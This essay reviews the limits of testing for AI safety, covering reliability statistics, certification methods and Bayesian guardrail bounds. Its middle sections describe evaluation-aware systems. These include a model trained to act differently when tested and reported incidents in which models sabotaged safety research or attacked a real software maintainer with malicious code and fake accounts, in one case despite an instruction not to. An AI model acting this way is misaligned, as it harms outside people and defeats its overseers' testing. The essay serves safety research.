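Self-driving cars are the best-known modern case. Human drivers in the United States cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. To estimate their death rate to within 20%, the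 fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years, assuming the true rate equals that of human drivers.

Littlewood and Strigini preferred a Bayesian approach, which starts with an observer's beliefs and updates them with evidence. They first considered an observer with no useful beliefs about a program, who treats every failure rate as equally likely. After *t*<sub>0</sub> hours without a failure, this observer should give the program a probability of *t*<sub>0</sub>/(*t*<sub>0</sub> + *t*) of surviving another *t* hours. That gives it a 50% chance of surviving another *t*<sub>0</sub> hours. To be 99% sure that the program will run for another year without failing, the observer would need to have seen it run for 99 years without a failure.

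They accept that this observer is unrealistic, since engineers usually know something about a program before they test it. But their second example shows how much an observer would have to know. Suppose an observer wants to conclude, after 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, that the program has an even chance of running for a million hours. In the most favourable case they worked out, the observer had to give it a 46% chance before the test began, so the test raised the probability by only about four percentage points.

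A good record with earlier products gives only limited assurance about the next one. If an observer starts with no idea how often a development method succeeds, and it then succeeds *n* times out of *n*, the probability that it succeeds again is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). By this formula, a company whose last ten AI models all turned out to be safe would have a one-in-twelve chance of failing with the next. The formula also assumes that the next model resembles the earlier ones, which is doubtful if the new model is much more capable.

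### What the rule assumes

The rule of three gives an upper limit on risk only if we assume that conditions in use match those in testing, trials are independent, people notice failures, and the system stays the same. These assumptions are reasonable for many machines, but for a catastrophe that can happen only once, each fails or becomes very hard to check.

Testers can easily sample ordinary requests to a chatbot, but to sample a world in which AI systems run the power grid and the army, they would first have to create one. Some AI systems can also detect when someone is testing them, and may behave better during the test.

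Failure-free operation in one setting can count as evidence of safety in another, but it is weaker evidence there. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a self-driving car that has driven 69 million miles in one city without a death, which in the example is enough to show that it is as safe as a human driver there. If its makers are 99% sure that a second city is no more dangerous, the car must drive about 19 million more miles without a death, in the second city, before they can make the same claim about it. If they are only 80% sure, it must drive about 170 million. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example in which 1,000 failure-free trials in the old setting raised confidence about the new one from 84% to 90%, where it levelled off. That limit depended on what the assessors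 had believed beforehand, so more trials in the old setting would have added almost nothing.

Requests to an AI model are unlikely to be independent trials, because copies of the model share the same weights. If a flaw appears only after a particular news event, a trillion failure-free requests before that event are no evidence that the flaw is absent, and every copy may fail at once afterwards. A catastrophe might also require many copies to act together, in which case no single request tests for it.

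Observed failures can help assessors with this problem. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) reports that failures can allow confidence in a bound to grow to certainty. A long run of successes may mean only that the tests keep repeating one another, whereas an occasional failure among the successes suggests that they don't. Makers of self-driving cars can learn from crashes in this way, but people assessing the risk of extinction have no such failures to observe.

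Failures also have to be observable and recorded in enough detail. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) describe a safety monitor that makes 50,000 decisions and gets four wrong, with two false alarms and two missed dangers. A log that records only "four failures" doesn't show how many dangers the monitor missed. They found that such a log can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when assessors try to use it cautiously. Some errors are also hard to observe. If the monitor makes the car brake, nobody sees whether a crash would have followed, so analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened.

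Extinction poses a more basic problem, because anyone alive to read the record will find no extinctions in it, however high the risk was. Near misses could serve as evidence instead, but only with a theory of how often events like them end in extinction.

The last assumption is that the system doesn't change. AI developers often replace their models, and each replacement is, strictly speaking, a new system with no record. Engineers can repair the fault and start counting failure-free operation again after an ordinary accident, but not after an irreversible catastrophe. Littlewood and Strigini also warn that a bad repair can make a program worse by any amount.

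### Adding what engineers already know

Engineers rarely rely on tests alone, because they also know how they built a system, what they checked and how similar systems turned out. The Bayesian approach can use this knowledge, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution, which gives a probability for every range of failure rates. Few people have beliefs that precise, and a distribution chosen for convenience may be more optimistic than anyone intended.

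Researchers in London developed conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this. The assessor states only what they can defend, such as "we are 90% confident that the car meets its design goal". The method then finds the prior distribution that gives the most pessimistic answer while still fitting this statement.

Zhao and colleagues applied it to the 275-million-mile problem. In their example, a car's makers aim for a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers, and are 90% confident before road testing that they have achieved it. In the worst case, a car that misses the goal is only just worse than a human driver, which makes the fault as hard to detect as possible. The makers start with odds of 9 to 1 that the car meets the goal and need 19 to 1 for 95% confidence, so the road test only has to roughly double the odds, which takes 69 million miles without a death. If they start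 with only 10% confidence, the test has to multiply the odds by 171, which takes 476 million miles, far more than RAND's figure.

Prior evidence can therefore cut the testing to a quarter, but only if it is already strong. Prior evidence also limits what tests can show. In this example, no number of failure-free miles would support a claim that the car is safer than its design goal, because the makers had no evidence for that before testing.

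For a self-driving car, the prior confidence might come from a simple backup system that stops the car in an emergency and that engineers can check by traditional methods. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that confidence in critical systems has always depended on thoroughly understanding how they work. They consider this infeasible for machine learning, because developers arrive at a trained model's inner workings by experiment and can't follow them in detail. Conservative Bayesian inference shows how much depends on this understanding but can't supply it.

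Even careful prior assessments are sometimes wrong. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) gives the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples. *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) describes a hypothetical case where 90% of newly certified airliner models have an accident risk of at most one in 10 million per flight, but the other 10% have a risk of one in 100. A passenger on a new model then faces a risk of up to about one in 1,000.

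Strigini recommends a second argument that would still hold if the main one failed. If the second argument limited the risk to one in 10,000 in that case, the passenger's overall risk would fall to about one in 100,000. This seems like good advice for AI developers too. They could gain more from an independent backup argument than from strengthening their main one.

### Extending use step by step

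Perhaps developers don't need a guarantee for a system's whole lifetime. They could start with a small number of users, wait, and expand if nothing goes wrong. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) formalizes this common practice by calculating a "confidence horizon", the amount of further use for which the risk stays below an agreed level. The horizon grows with each period without failure.

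Strigini, in *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs*, supposes we are 90% confident that a car almost never has serious mishaps, and know nothing about how bad it is otherwise. After a year of driving without a mishap, the chance of none in the next five years of driving is at least about 94%. The remaining 10% of doubt can't lower that chance further because a very bad car would probably have failed already, and a slightly bad one will probably last a while longer. If those five years also pass without a mishap, the six-year record supports the same level of confidence in another thirty. The makers can therefore expand the fleet very quickly.

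The guarantee at each step is modest, though. A 6% chance of a crash might be acceptable. But if we would accept at most a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, then by the same calculation a clean year justifies only about 13 more minutes of operation.

Philip Koopman, a self-driving car safety specialist, has criticised the method when it rests only on tests and accumulated experience. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that early users face the greatest uncertainty, but think exposing them to it is ethical if there is enough evidence from the start that the risk is tolerable. Early users of a self-driving car can choose to take part, and regulators can recall the cars after a crash. A system that could cause a global catastrophe would put everyone at risk from the start, and recalling it after a failure may be impossible.

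### Trusting the AI less

Bloomfield and Rushby would rather not have to prove that an AI component is reliable. In what they call the dependability perspective, engineers assume the AI will sometimes fail and surround it with simpler systems, or guards, that detect its errors and prevent harm. Most of the confidence then comes from the guards, which people can design and check in the traditional way. In the contrasting trustworthiness perspective, engineers try to make the AI itself reliable through training and testing. Bloomfield and Rushby think most real systems will need some of both.

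This approach requires less testing because nobody has to show that the AI has an extremely low failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini described a similar policy in the British nuclear industry, where assessors following the guidelines could never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Plants had to get the rest of their safety from separate protection systems. Testers can check a bound of one in 10,000 with about 30,000 realistic trials.

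However, a guard needs information about its surroundings. A guard for a self-driving car has to detect pedestrians, which usually takes machine learning, so part of the original problem comes back. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using different kinds of sensors and software, or limiting the car to narrow conditions in which it is easier to assess. As with the voting programs, engineers can't simply multiply the failure rates of the AI and its guard, because the same fog may cause both to fail.

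It is much harder to say what a guard should look for in general-purpose AI, and Bloomfield and Rushby rely more on resilience, the ability to recover after a failure. They acknowledge that resilience is "not directly applicable" to existential or irreversible risks, although some of its methods could help people spot early warnings and near misses. They tentatively suggest that existential risks might require a failure rate of around 10<sup>−12</sup>. If that rate is per hour, a test would have to run without failure for more than 100 million years just to give an even chance of another failure-free run of the same length.

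### A certificate for AI systems

Laws such as the European Union's AI Act require developers to show that high-risk systems are safe, but don't say what failure rate is acceptable. In April, Levy and Perl (2026) proposed in *Bounding the Black Box* that a regulator set a maximum failure rate and the range of inputs it applies to. The developer would then use two statistical tools, RoMA and gRoMA, to show that the system stays below the maximum. The tools need only the system's outputs, so they work on models whose inner workings are secret or too complicated to understand.

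RoMA could test a car's braking system that recognises pedestrians in camera images. It starts with an image that the system classifies correctly and makes many slightly altered copies, for instance with added glare. For each copy, it records the score the system gives the leading wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, RoMA uses the curve to calculate how often a wrong answer would score highest. gRoMA repeats this for many images, averages the results, and adds a margin of error from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true one.

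The resulting certificate covers chosen kinds of random variation around chosen kinds of input. Levy and Perl exclude deliberate attacks, unfamiliar inputs and "black swan" events, and the certificate lapses if the surroundings change materially or the developer makes a major update. These limits are sensible for a braking system, but they leave out most of the ways people fear an advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.

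Even within its scope, the method would struggle to reach the rate of one in a billion per hour that Levy and Perl use for the braking system. RoMA uses a bell curve to estimate the probability of failures too rare to appear in the sample, including probabilities lower than the rule of three could establish from the same data. An event with a probability of one in a billion lies about six standard deviations from the average, where there are no data to confirm that the curve still fits. For language models, the scores often don't follow a bell curve when the alterations are typing errors.

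In one check against exact results, RoMA estimated 94.44% where the true figure was 94.61%. That is impressive for a system that goes wrong about 5% of the time, but the error is 1.7 million times one in a billion. To reduce the margin from Hoeffding's inequality to one in a billion with 99% confidence, a developer would need about 2.3 × 10<sup>18</sup> images, which would take 73 years at a billion images per second.

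Levy and Perl describe the braking system as a proof of concept and say that full validation would require certifying a real deployed system. The first stage of their proposal may be the more useful part, because regulators would have to state publicly how much risk they accept.

### Cost or principle?

For failures that can happen many times, the limit is practical. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, so together they cover 275 million miles in under an hour. If self-driving cars were as common as ordinary ones, we would quickly learn how safe they are, but the public would have to take the risk before anyone had measured it.

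More spending can't provide more trials of a catastrophe that can happen only once, because developers can copy the model but not the world it will change. Years without failure accumulate one at a time, so failure-free operation alone can't establish a very low risk before people have to decide whether to go ahead. This limit is one of principle, but it doesn't rule out bounding the risk with other evidence, such as a proof that a design can't do a certain kind of harm, or an estimate of rare failures from a model's internals.

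The same arithmetic applies to aircraft, nuclear reactors and any experiment that could go wrong on a global scale. Bishop and colleagues explain that Western aviation regulators accept evidence of good engineering practice instead of statistical proof that software meets the one-in-a-billion standard. According to Levy and Perl, nobody has attributed a commercial crash to a failure of software certified in this way. So a system can be extremely safe even if nobody could have shown this by testing it beforehand.

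AI developers are worse off than aircraft engineers mainly because they can't yet offer the same substitute for testing. Aircraft engineers can justify each line of flight software by tracing it to a requirement, but nobody can do that for the billions of weights in a language model.

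## Systems that behave differently when tested

A failure-free test record is evidence about future failures only if the system keeps behaving as it did during testing. An AI system that could tell tests from real use might behave well in tests and badly elsewhere. Longer testing would then extend its perfect record without revealing the bad behavior.

### Truthful until a set date

Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, compares two AIs in Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*. One tells people the truth. The other tells the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on January 1, 2026, and then lies to achieve its goals. Before then, both give the same answers to every question. Arvan concludes that no research could show which AI people had built until it was too late.

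The date has passed without any AI taking power, so that hypothesis is false. But the same hypothesis with a date in 2027 fits everything people have seen so far. Waiting rules out these rival hypotheses one at a time, and there is always another with a later date.

In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed the same puzzle about emeralds. He called a thing "grue" if people examine it before some future date and it is green, or if they don't examine it by then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, though the second implies that emeralds dug up after the date will be blue. Statisticians would call this a failure of identifiability, because examining more emeralds before the date could not show which hypothesis is true.

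Goodman wanted to explain why we are right not to expect blue emeralds. He answered that people have long made successful predictions using "green" but none using "grue".

Arvan adds that infinitely many misaligned goals fit any set of test results. That is true, but it doesn't make any of those goals likely. Infinitely many hypotheses about blue emeralds fit the record too. A better reason to worry about AI is that a system, unlike an emerald, which can't detect the date and has nothing to gain by changing colour, might be able to detect a test and might do better at its task, or at some goal of its own, by behaving differently in it.

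### What the theorem assumes and proves

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) states this worry as a theorem. Testers can see only a finite set of possible exchanges with a system, but a hypothesis about its alignment specifies how it would behave in every exchange. The system may also receive a signal correlated with being tested, such as the wording of its instructions, and it is evaluation-aware if its behaviour depends on that signal. A system can meet this definition without any intention to deceive, for example by overfitting to the style of test questions.

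Normative indistinguishability occurs when two different hypotheses about alignment give the same probability to everything the testers could observe. The theorem has three assumptions:

- The testers see behaviour in only finitely many exchanges.
- Some of the possible systems can act on the signal.
- Two of the possible systems behave identically in every exchange the testers can see, whatever the signal is during the test, and differently in some other exchange.

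No test of this kind can therefore tell those two systems apart. The probability of any exchange depends on the testers' messages, the signal and the system's replies. The messages and the signal follow the same pattern for both systems, and by the third assumption so do the replies. Any given set of results is therefore as likely with one system as with the other.

The proof depends almost entirely on the third assumption, and it would also hold for systems that receive no signal. Evaluation awareness explains why the usual remedy, drawing tests at random from real use, fails. With random sampling, a system that fails on 1% of real requests normally also fails on about 1% of tests, but an evaluation-aware system could fail on every real request and never in a test.

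Any bound on risk also depends on how likely the unsafe system is, which the theorem leaves open. Suppose testers start by giving a new system a 90% chance of being safe, a 9% chance of being unsafe in ways that tests would reveal, and a 1% chance of being unsafe only outside tests. If the system passes a very long series of tests, the 9% falls to almost zero. The chance that the system is safe rises to 90/91, or about 98.9%, leaving about a 1.1% chance that it is unsafe only outside tests. More tests can't reduce that remaining risk, because both remaining hypotheses predict that the system will pass every test.

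Santos-Grueiro calls the theorem a conditional limit, not a universal impossibility result. The theorem also does not imply that testing is useless or that a well-behaved system is deceptive.

### A lava bridge and a chameleon

To illustrate the theorem, Santos-Grueiro simulated agents that cross a ten-by-ten grid containing lava and a bridge. In the tests, blue guardrails always surround the bridge. In real use, they are there only half the time. The first agent always avoids the lava, while the second takes the safe path when it detects plenty of guardrails and a risky shortcut when it doesn't. In 100,000 test runs each, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In real use, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%.

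Testers could catch the second agent by removing the guardrails from some tests. But they would first have to realise that its behaviour depended on the guardrails, and a language model's behaviour could depend on any of a great many cues.

Santos-Grueiro also built a "Chameleon" by training Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, on about 1,500 examples. It learned to output the label "refuse" when its instructions indicated that it was being evaluated, and "comply" when they indicated that it was in use. On new questions, it output the right label every time, as long as the instructions kept their original wording.

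With reworded instructions, the model gave the right label in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases, down from 100%. In 1,920 cases it gave neither label, so it had mostly stopped using the required format. In the other 960 it answered "refuse" 959 times, whether the instructions described a test or real use. Santos-Grueiro calls the 84-point drop a "policy risk gap" and takes it to mean that the model chose a different policy in about 84% of cases, but these results don't support that interpretation.

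The original result still shows that ordinary training can give a model two modes of behaviour, and that testing it in one mode won't reveal the other. But Santos-Grueiro did this on purpose, so the result is little evidence of how often developers do it by accident.

### Two barriers to a certificate

*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) combines the limits of testing with the limits of computation. The computational limit, which it calls the "semantic barrier", comes from Rice's theorem and the NP-completeness of checking neural networks. Agarwal accepts that Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to deployed language models, because they are finite.

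The "statistical barrier" is closer to Santos-Grueiro's theorem. A verifier that finishes in a reasonable time can try only finitely many inputs. Agarwal assumes that for any finite set of inputs, some aligned system and some misaligned one agree on all of them. The verifier must give both the same verdict, so it either passes the misaligned system and isn't sound, or rejects the aligned one and isn't complete.

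The paper's example is a family of systems that each have one adjustable number, θ, between 0 and 1. A system receives an input between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the input is greater than θ, and 0 otherwise. It counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. A system with θ = 0.04 is aligned and one with θ = 0.06 isn't, but their outputs differ only on inputs above 0.04 and up to 0.06, so tests on other inputs can't distinguish them.

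But testers who know the standard can settle every case except θ = 0.05 with a single test, by trying the input 0.05. If the output is 1, θ is below 0.05 and the system is aligned. If the output is 0, the system is misaligned unless θ is exactly 0.05. A verifier that can read θ doesn't need to run any tests. Agarwal also proves that *n* tests must leave a gap of at least 1/(2(*n* + 1)) in which aligned systems fail to get a certificate, but that proof lets someone choose the standard after the testers have chosen their inputs.

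Like Gumbau Mezquita's result about spot checks, the statistical barrier therefore limits only verifiers that see just inputs and outputs. In an experiment, Agarwal trained a small network with two inputs to output at least 0.5 whenever both inputs were between 0.5 and 1. A method called interval bound propagation then used the network's weights to calculate a lower bound on its output across a given region. It certified that the output was at least 0.5 throughout a box covering 49% of the required region, without testing the infinitely many inputs in the box individually.

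For boxes covering 64% or more, the method was inconclusive. For the full region, it could guarantee only an output of at least 0.0002. Agarwal treats the inconclusive results as incompleteness, but the network was right on only 95% of a grid of test points. The network may break the rule somewhere, in which case withholding the certificate was correct.

Agarwal concludes, as Gumbau Mezquita did, that no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable. For neural networks, this follows from the semantic barrier alone if P and NP are different. Because of the statistical barrier, pure testing would face the same limit even if P and NP were equal.

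The paper's most useful advice may be that anyone making a safety claim should state which of the three properties they gave up, which inputs the claim covers and what it leaves out. For example, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to produce disallowed content. Agarwal accepts the figure as accurate for the company's own test set, but the figure puts no limit on what GPT-4 does on other inputs.

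### Models that notice tests

Some AI models now often suspect they are being tested. Much of the recent evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models. In April 2026 it reported tests of whether models would continue sabotaging safety research once the sabotage was under way. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time, and Opus 4.7 never did. UK AISI urged caution about these results, partly because models were becoming more aware of being evaluated.

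In July, during a UK AISI cybersecurity exercise with internet access, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked a real software maintainer who had nothing to do with the exercise. It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to press for the code's approval. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

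In this case the model mistook reality for a test, stating that the maintainer was a simulated character. To find out why, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the incident in a simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). They edited the model's notes to include up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was real and outside the exercise. With enough of this evidence, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. But it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 pieces. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs. A tester who had only asked the model questions would have been misled about what it would do.

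Järviniemi and colleagues then ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios of the same general kind. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3%, and Opus 5.5 never did.

Anthropic's newer models appeared to behave better, but they were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs, but it identified the purpose 45% of the time when asked afterwards. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say with confidence whether the newer models are better behaved or just better at recognising the test. Both explanations predict the same scores, which is the problem Santos-Grueiro's theorem describes. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree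 about which explanation is right.

The behaviour of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was even harder to interpret. In 89% of runs, it correctly stated that the results of its actions were fabricated. It tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, but it might have behaved differently if it had believed the targets were real. A model may behave worse than it would in real use if it thinks nothing is real, or better if it recognises that its conduct is being tested.

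Models can also suspect they are in a simulation when they aren't. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI report that this happened in 0.76% of real use inside the company. They recommend counting bad behaviour as evidence of misalignment even when the model says it is in a simulation. This seems right to me, since a model that attacks people whenever it wrongly concludes they are simulated is dangerous.

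Their evidence comes only from cybersecurity exercises and relies heavily on the reasoning that models write down as they work. A model might notice a test without writing about it, in which case the true rates of awareness would be higher.

### Does the argument prove too much?

The argument that finite evidence can never justify trusting an AI must be flawed, at least in its strongest form, because it would also rule out crossing a bridge, taking a medicine or hiring a babysitter, all of which people reasonably do. The evidence in those cases is also finite, and a bridge that will collapse next week may have the same record so far as one that will stand for a century.

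One reply is that bridges and medicines don't behave differently when tested. A bridge carries a test load the same way it carries traffic of equal weight. A pill doesn't respond to being in a clinical trial, though patients and doctors do, which is why researchers often hide from them who is getting the real drug.

In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars recognised official emissions tests and reduced emissions only during those tests. Researchers had already found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. The case supports the worry about systems that recognise tests, but it also shows that a different kind of test can sometimes catch them.

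People also behave differently when tested, but we still trust some people. We know a lot about how humans work, from being human and from living with others. We have usually seen the people we trust in many situations, including some where they didn't think anyone was watching. Most of them also have too little power to do irreparable damage. Each of these reasons for trust is weaker for an advanced AI, whose mind may be unlike ours and which might have millions of copies.

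Arvan accepts the comparison with people. He thinks we can get adequately aligned behaviour from AI only the way we get it from humans, through police, armies and social practices that reward good conduct and deter bad. But an AI that responds to deterrence only until January 1, 2027 fits today's evidence as well as one that always will. So if his argument shows that we can't learn from safety tests, it also shows that we can't learn that deterrence works.

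The objection therefore refutes the claim that no evidence can ever favour the safe hypothesis. It doesn't refute the narrower claim that, when a system can recognise tests, passing them isn't enough to show that it is safe.

### What could break the tie

An AI that always tells the truth follows a simpler rule than one that waits for a certain date to start lying, so a preference for simple hypotheses would favour the truthful AI. Goodman noticed that which rule is simpler depends on which words we treat as basic. If our basic words were "grue" and its opposite "bleen", which swaps the two colours, "green" would need the longer definition with a date in it. This problem is less serious for a machine, because a machine that acts on the date needs some way of detecting it, whatever words we use.

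Preferring the simplest explanation of a system's behaviour is less reassuring when the rival explanations are more natural. "Do whatever the testers reward" is about as simple as "be honest", and both predict the same behaviour in every test where the testers can recognise honesty.

Santos-Grueiro argues that we can't rely on simplicity in practice, because the Chameleon learned to behave conditionally from a small amount of standard training. But its training examples explicitly required two kinds of behaviour, so no simpler rule would have fitted them. A model that learned to behave conditionally from examples that didn't require it would be stronger evidence.

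Knowing how developers trained a system can also help. If nothing in training rewarded the system for telling tests from real use, testers have a reason to start by assuming a less than 1% chance that it is unsafe only outside tests. Training can also give testers reason for concern. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that Mythos 5's training favoured reasoning that reaches whatever conclusion allows the task to continue, but they lacked the detailed information about its training needed to check.

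Inspecting a system's internals might settle the matter more directly. If two systems respond differently to the same input in the same circumstances, and chance plays no part, they must differ internally. Santos-Grueiro suggests recording both a model's answers and its internal activity during tests, but doesn't claim that present tools can guarantee anything.

Arvan objects that research on internals also covers only a tiny fraction of the situations an AI could face. This is true of methods that record a network's activity in particular runs, but a proof about the weights can cover infinitely many inputs at once, as Agarwal's small network shows. A proof that no information about the date could affect a system's output would rule out every rival hypothesis in which the system's behavior depends on the date. Nobody can yet prove this for a large language model with access to the outside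 world.

The remaining option is to use tests that the system can't recognise. Santos-Grueiro derives a limit on how much a system's behaviour can differ between tests and real use when it has little information about which it is in. Suppose the two are equally likely beforehand, and let *I* be the total information the system's observations give it about which it is in, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The probability of any action can then differ between the two by at most √(2*I*). If *I* is zero, the system must behave the same way in both. If *I* is 0.005, the limit is 10 percentage points. To guarantee a difference of no more than one in a million using this formula, *I* must be at most 5 × 10<sup>−13</sup>.

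Removing that much information would be very hard. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* describes an April experiment in which the institute ran OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in an isolated environment. Despite initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating the system and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

Testers can fake some cues easily. If Arvan's AI were waiting only for a certain date, they could expose it by setting its clock forward. Simulating a world in which an AI has power over humanity is much harder. Even if the model couldn't tell the simulation from reality, the test would be a good guide to its behavior only if the designers had correctly guessed what such a world would be like.

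## Bounds on harm that have been proved, and what they assume

Researchers have proved several statistical bounds for learning systems, and any one of them refutes the claim that nobody can give a statistical guarantee about such a system. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) derive bounds that hold even when the system doesn't know which account of the world is true. But every such bound depends on assumptions about which accounts are possible, and its usefulness depends on those assumptions.

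### A committee with one correct member

Bengio and colleagues imagine a committee whose members have different theories of the world, all of which fit the data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. Each member estimates how likely a proposed action is to cause harm. If the committee acts only when every member puts the risk below 1%, the true risk is also below 1%, because the member with the correct theory is among them. A majority vote wouldn't guarantee this, because that member could be outvoted.

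In the mathematical version, each theory starts with a prior weight, which represents how plausible it is before any data arrive. The weights add up to 1. After each observation, the system multiplies each theory's weight by the probability the theory gave to that observation, then rescales all the weights so they add up to 1 again, which gives the posterior weights. A guardrail could use these weights to calculate a bound for each action an AI proposes, and block the action if the bound is too high.

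The simpler of the two main results assumes that the observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution. The system looks for a cautious theory, the one with the largest product of posterior weight and probability of harm. Suppose there are three theories:

| Theory | Posterior weight | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 1% | 0.009 |
| B | 0.09 | 20% | 0.018 |
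| C | 0.01 | 90% | 0.009 |

B is the cautious theory, so the system treats the risk as 20%, although the weighted average of the three theories is only 3.6%.

If C is true, 20% is far too low. But the theorem shows that such errors stop once there is enough data, because the true theory eventually has more weight than any other. From then on, the cautious theory has no more weight than the true theory. Its weight multiplied by its probability of harm is still at least as large as the true theory's, so its probability of harm must be at least as high.

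The theorem doesn't determine how much data is enough, so an operator can't tell whether the system has reached that point. Its assumption about the data is also unrealistic for an AI that acts in the world, because the AI's actions affect what it observes next.

### A floor under the true theory

The other result doesn't assume that observations are independent. When they aren't, the true theory may never come to dominate, but its weight probably won't fall very far.

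Let *W* be 1 divided by the true theory's posterior weight. If its prior weight is 0.01, *W* starts at 100. Each observation multiplies *W* by *m*/*p*, where *p* is the probability the true theory gave the observation and *m* is the weighted average of the probabilities all the theories gave it.

Suppose the true theory gives rain a 50% chance and the weighted average gives it 80%. If it rains, *W* grows by a factor of 0.8/0.5, or 1.6. If it stays dry, *W* shrinks by a factor of 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. The true chance of rain is 50%, so the average factor is 1. In general, if the true theory gives an observation probability *p* and the weighted average gives it *m*, the average factor is the sum of *p* × *m*/*p* over all the observations that the true theory allows. The *p*s cancel, leaving a sum of values of *m*, which can't exceed 1, so *W* never rises on average.

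In 1939 the mathematician Jean Ville proved that if a quantity is never negative and never rises on average, the probability that it ever reaches *k* times its starting value is at most 1/*k*. Bengio and colleagues explain this with a share whose price never rises on average. If the price had more than a 5% chance of reaching 20 times what you paid, you could make a profit on average by waiting to sell until it did, which is impossible.

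Let *k* be 1/δ, where δ is the chance of error we are willing to accept. Ville's inequality then implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior weight never falls below δ times its prior weight. For example, if the prior weight is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, *W* has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 2,000, so the true theory's weight has at least a 95% chance of staying above 0.0005 forever.

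The weight can come very close to this floor. Suppose a rival theory assigns probability 1 to the first observation, the true theory assigns it 5%, and both make the same predictions afterwards. With 5% probability, the observation occurs and the true theory's weight drops from 0.01 to about 0.0005, and no later observation can restore it.

The floor gives a bound on harm. The true theory's probability of harm is its product divided by its weight, so that probability is at most the product divided by 0.0005. Nobody knows which theory is true, so the system uses the largest product of any theory. In the example with A, B and C, that is 0.018, which gives a bound of 36. This bound is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1. To get a bound of one in a million, every product would have to be at most 5 × 10<sup>−10</sup>. A theory with a weight of one in a thousand would then have to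 assign harm a probability of at most one in two million.

A stronger version takes the highest probability of harm given by any theory in a set of plausible ones. A theory is in the set if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all the more plausible ones. If α is just under 0.0005, then with at least 95% probability the set includes the true theory at all times. The bound can no longer exceed 1, but a single theory with a weight of 0.1% can block an action if it gives a high probability of harm. In the example, the bound is 90% because C is in the set.

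These figures also allow a 5% chance that the bound fails. Reducing that chance to one in a million means setting δ to one in a million, which lowers the floor to 10<sup>−8</sup>, so theories with a weight of one in 100 million could block actions. The prior weight of 0.01 was also a guess, since people who don't know which theory is true don't know its prior weight either.

The bound doesn't solve the problem of AI systems that behave well only in tests. In the earlier example, a long series of successful tests left a 1.1% chance that a system was unsafe outside them. That probability is far above the floor, and the method guards against the worst hypothesis it can't rule out, so the guardrail would have to treat the system as unsafe outside tests.

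Bengio and colleagues tested guardrails in a game with ten possible actions. A hidden ten-bit string, one of 1,024 possible strings, determined each action's average reward, and the game ended in an explosion if a reward was too high. The stronger guardrail rejected almost every action when α was close to 0, so the agent rarely died but earned little. As α approached 1, the guardrail rejected few actions and the agent often died. The theorem gives a guarantee in this game only if α is below about 0.001. At much larger values, the guardrail usually underestimated the harm from actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

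The agent often died even with a guardrail that used the true theory, when that guardrail allowed actions with a risk of up to 10%. If 25 actions each carry a 10% risk of explosion, the chance of at least one explosion is about 93%.

### Realizability and the meaning of harm

Bengio and colleagues write that the bounds "depend on the unknown true theory having nonzero prior weight". This is the realizability assumption, that the true theory is among those being considered. To show what can go wrong without it, they suppose that a coin is fair, but the only theories with any weight are that it favours heads and that it favours tails to the same degree. The weights then swing back and forth forever, so an observer would be almost certain at some times that the coin favours heads and at others that it favours tails.

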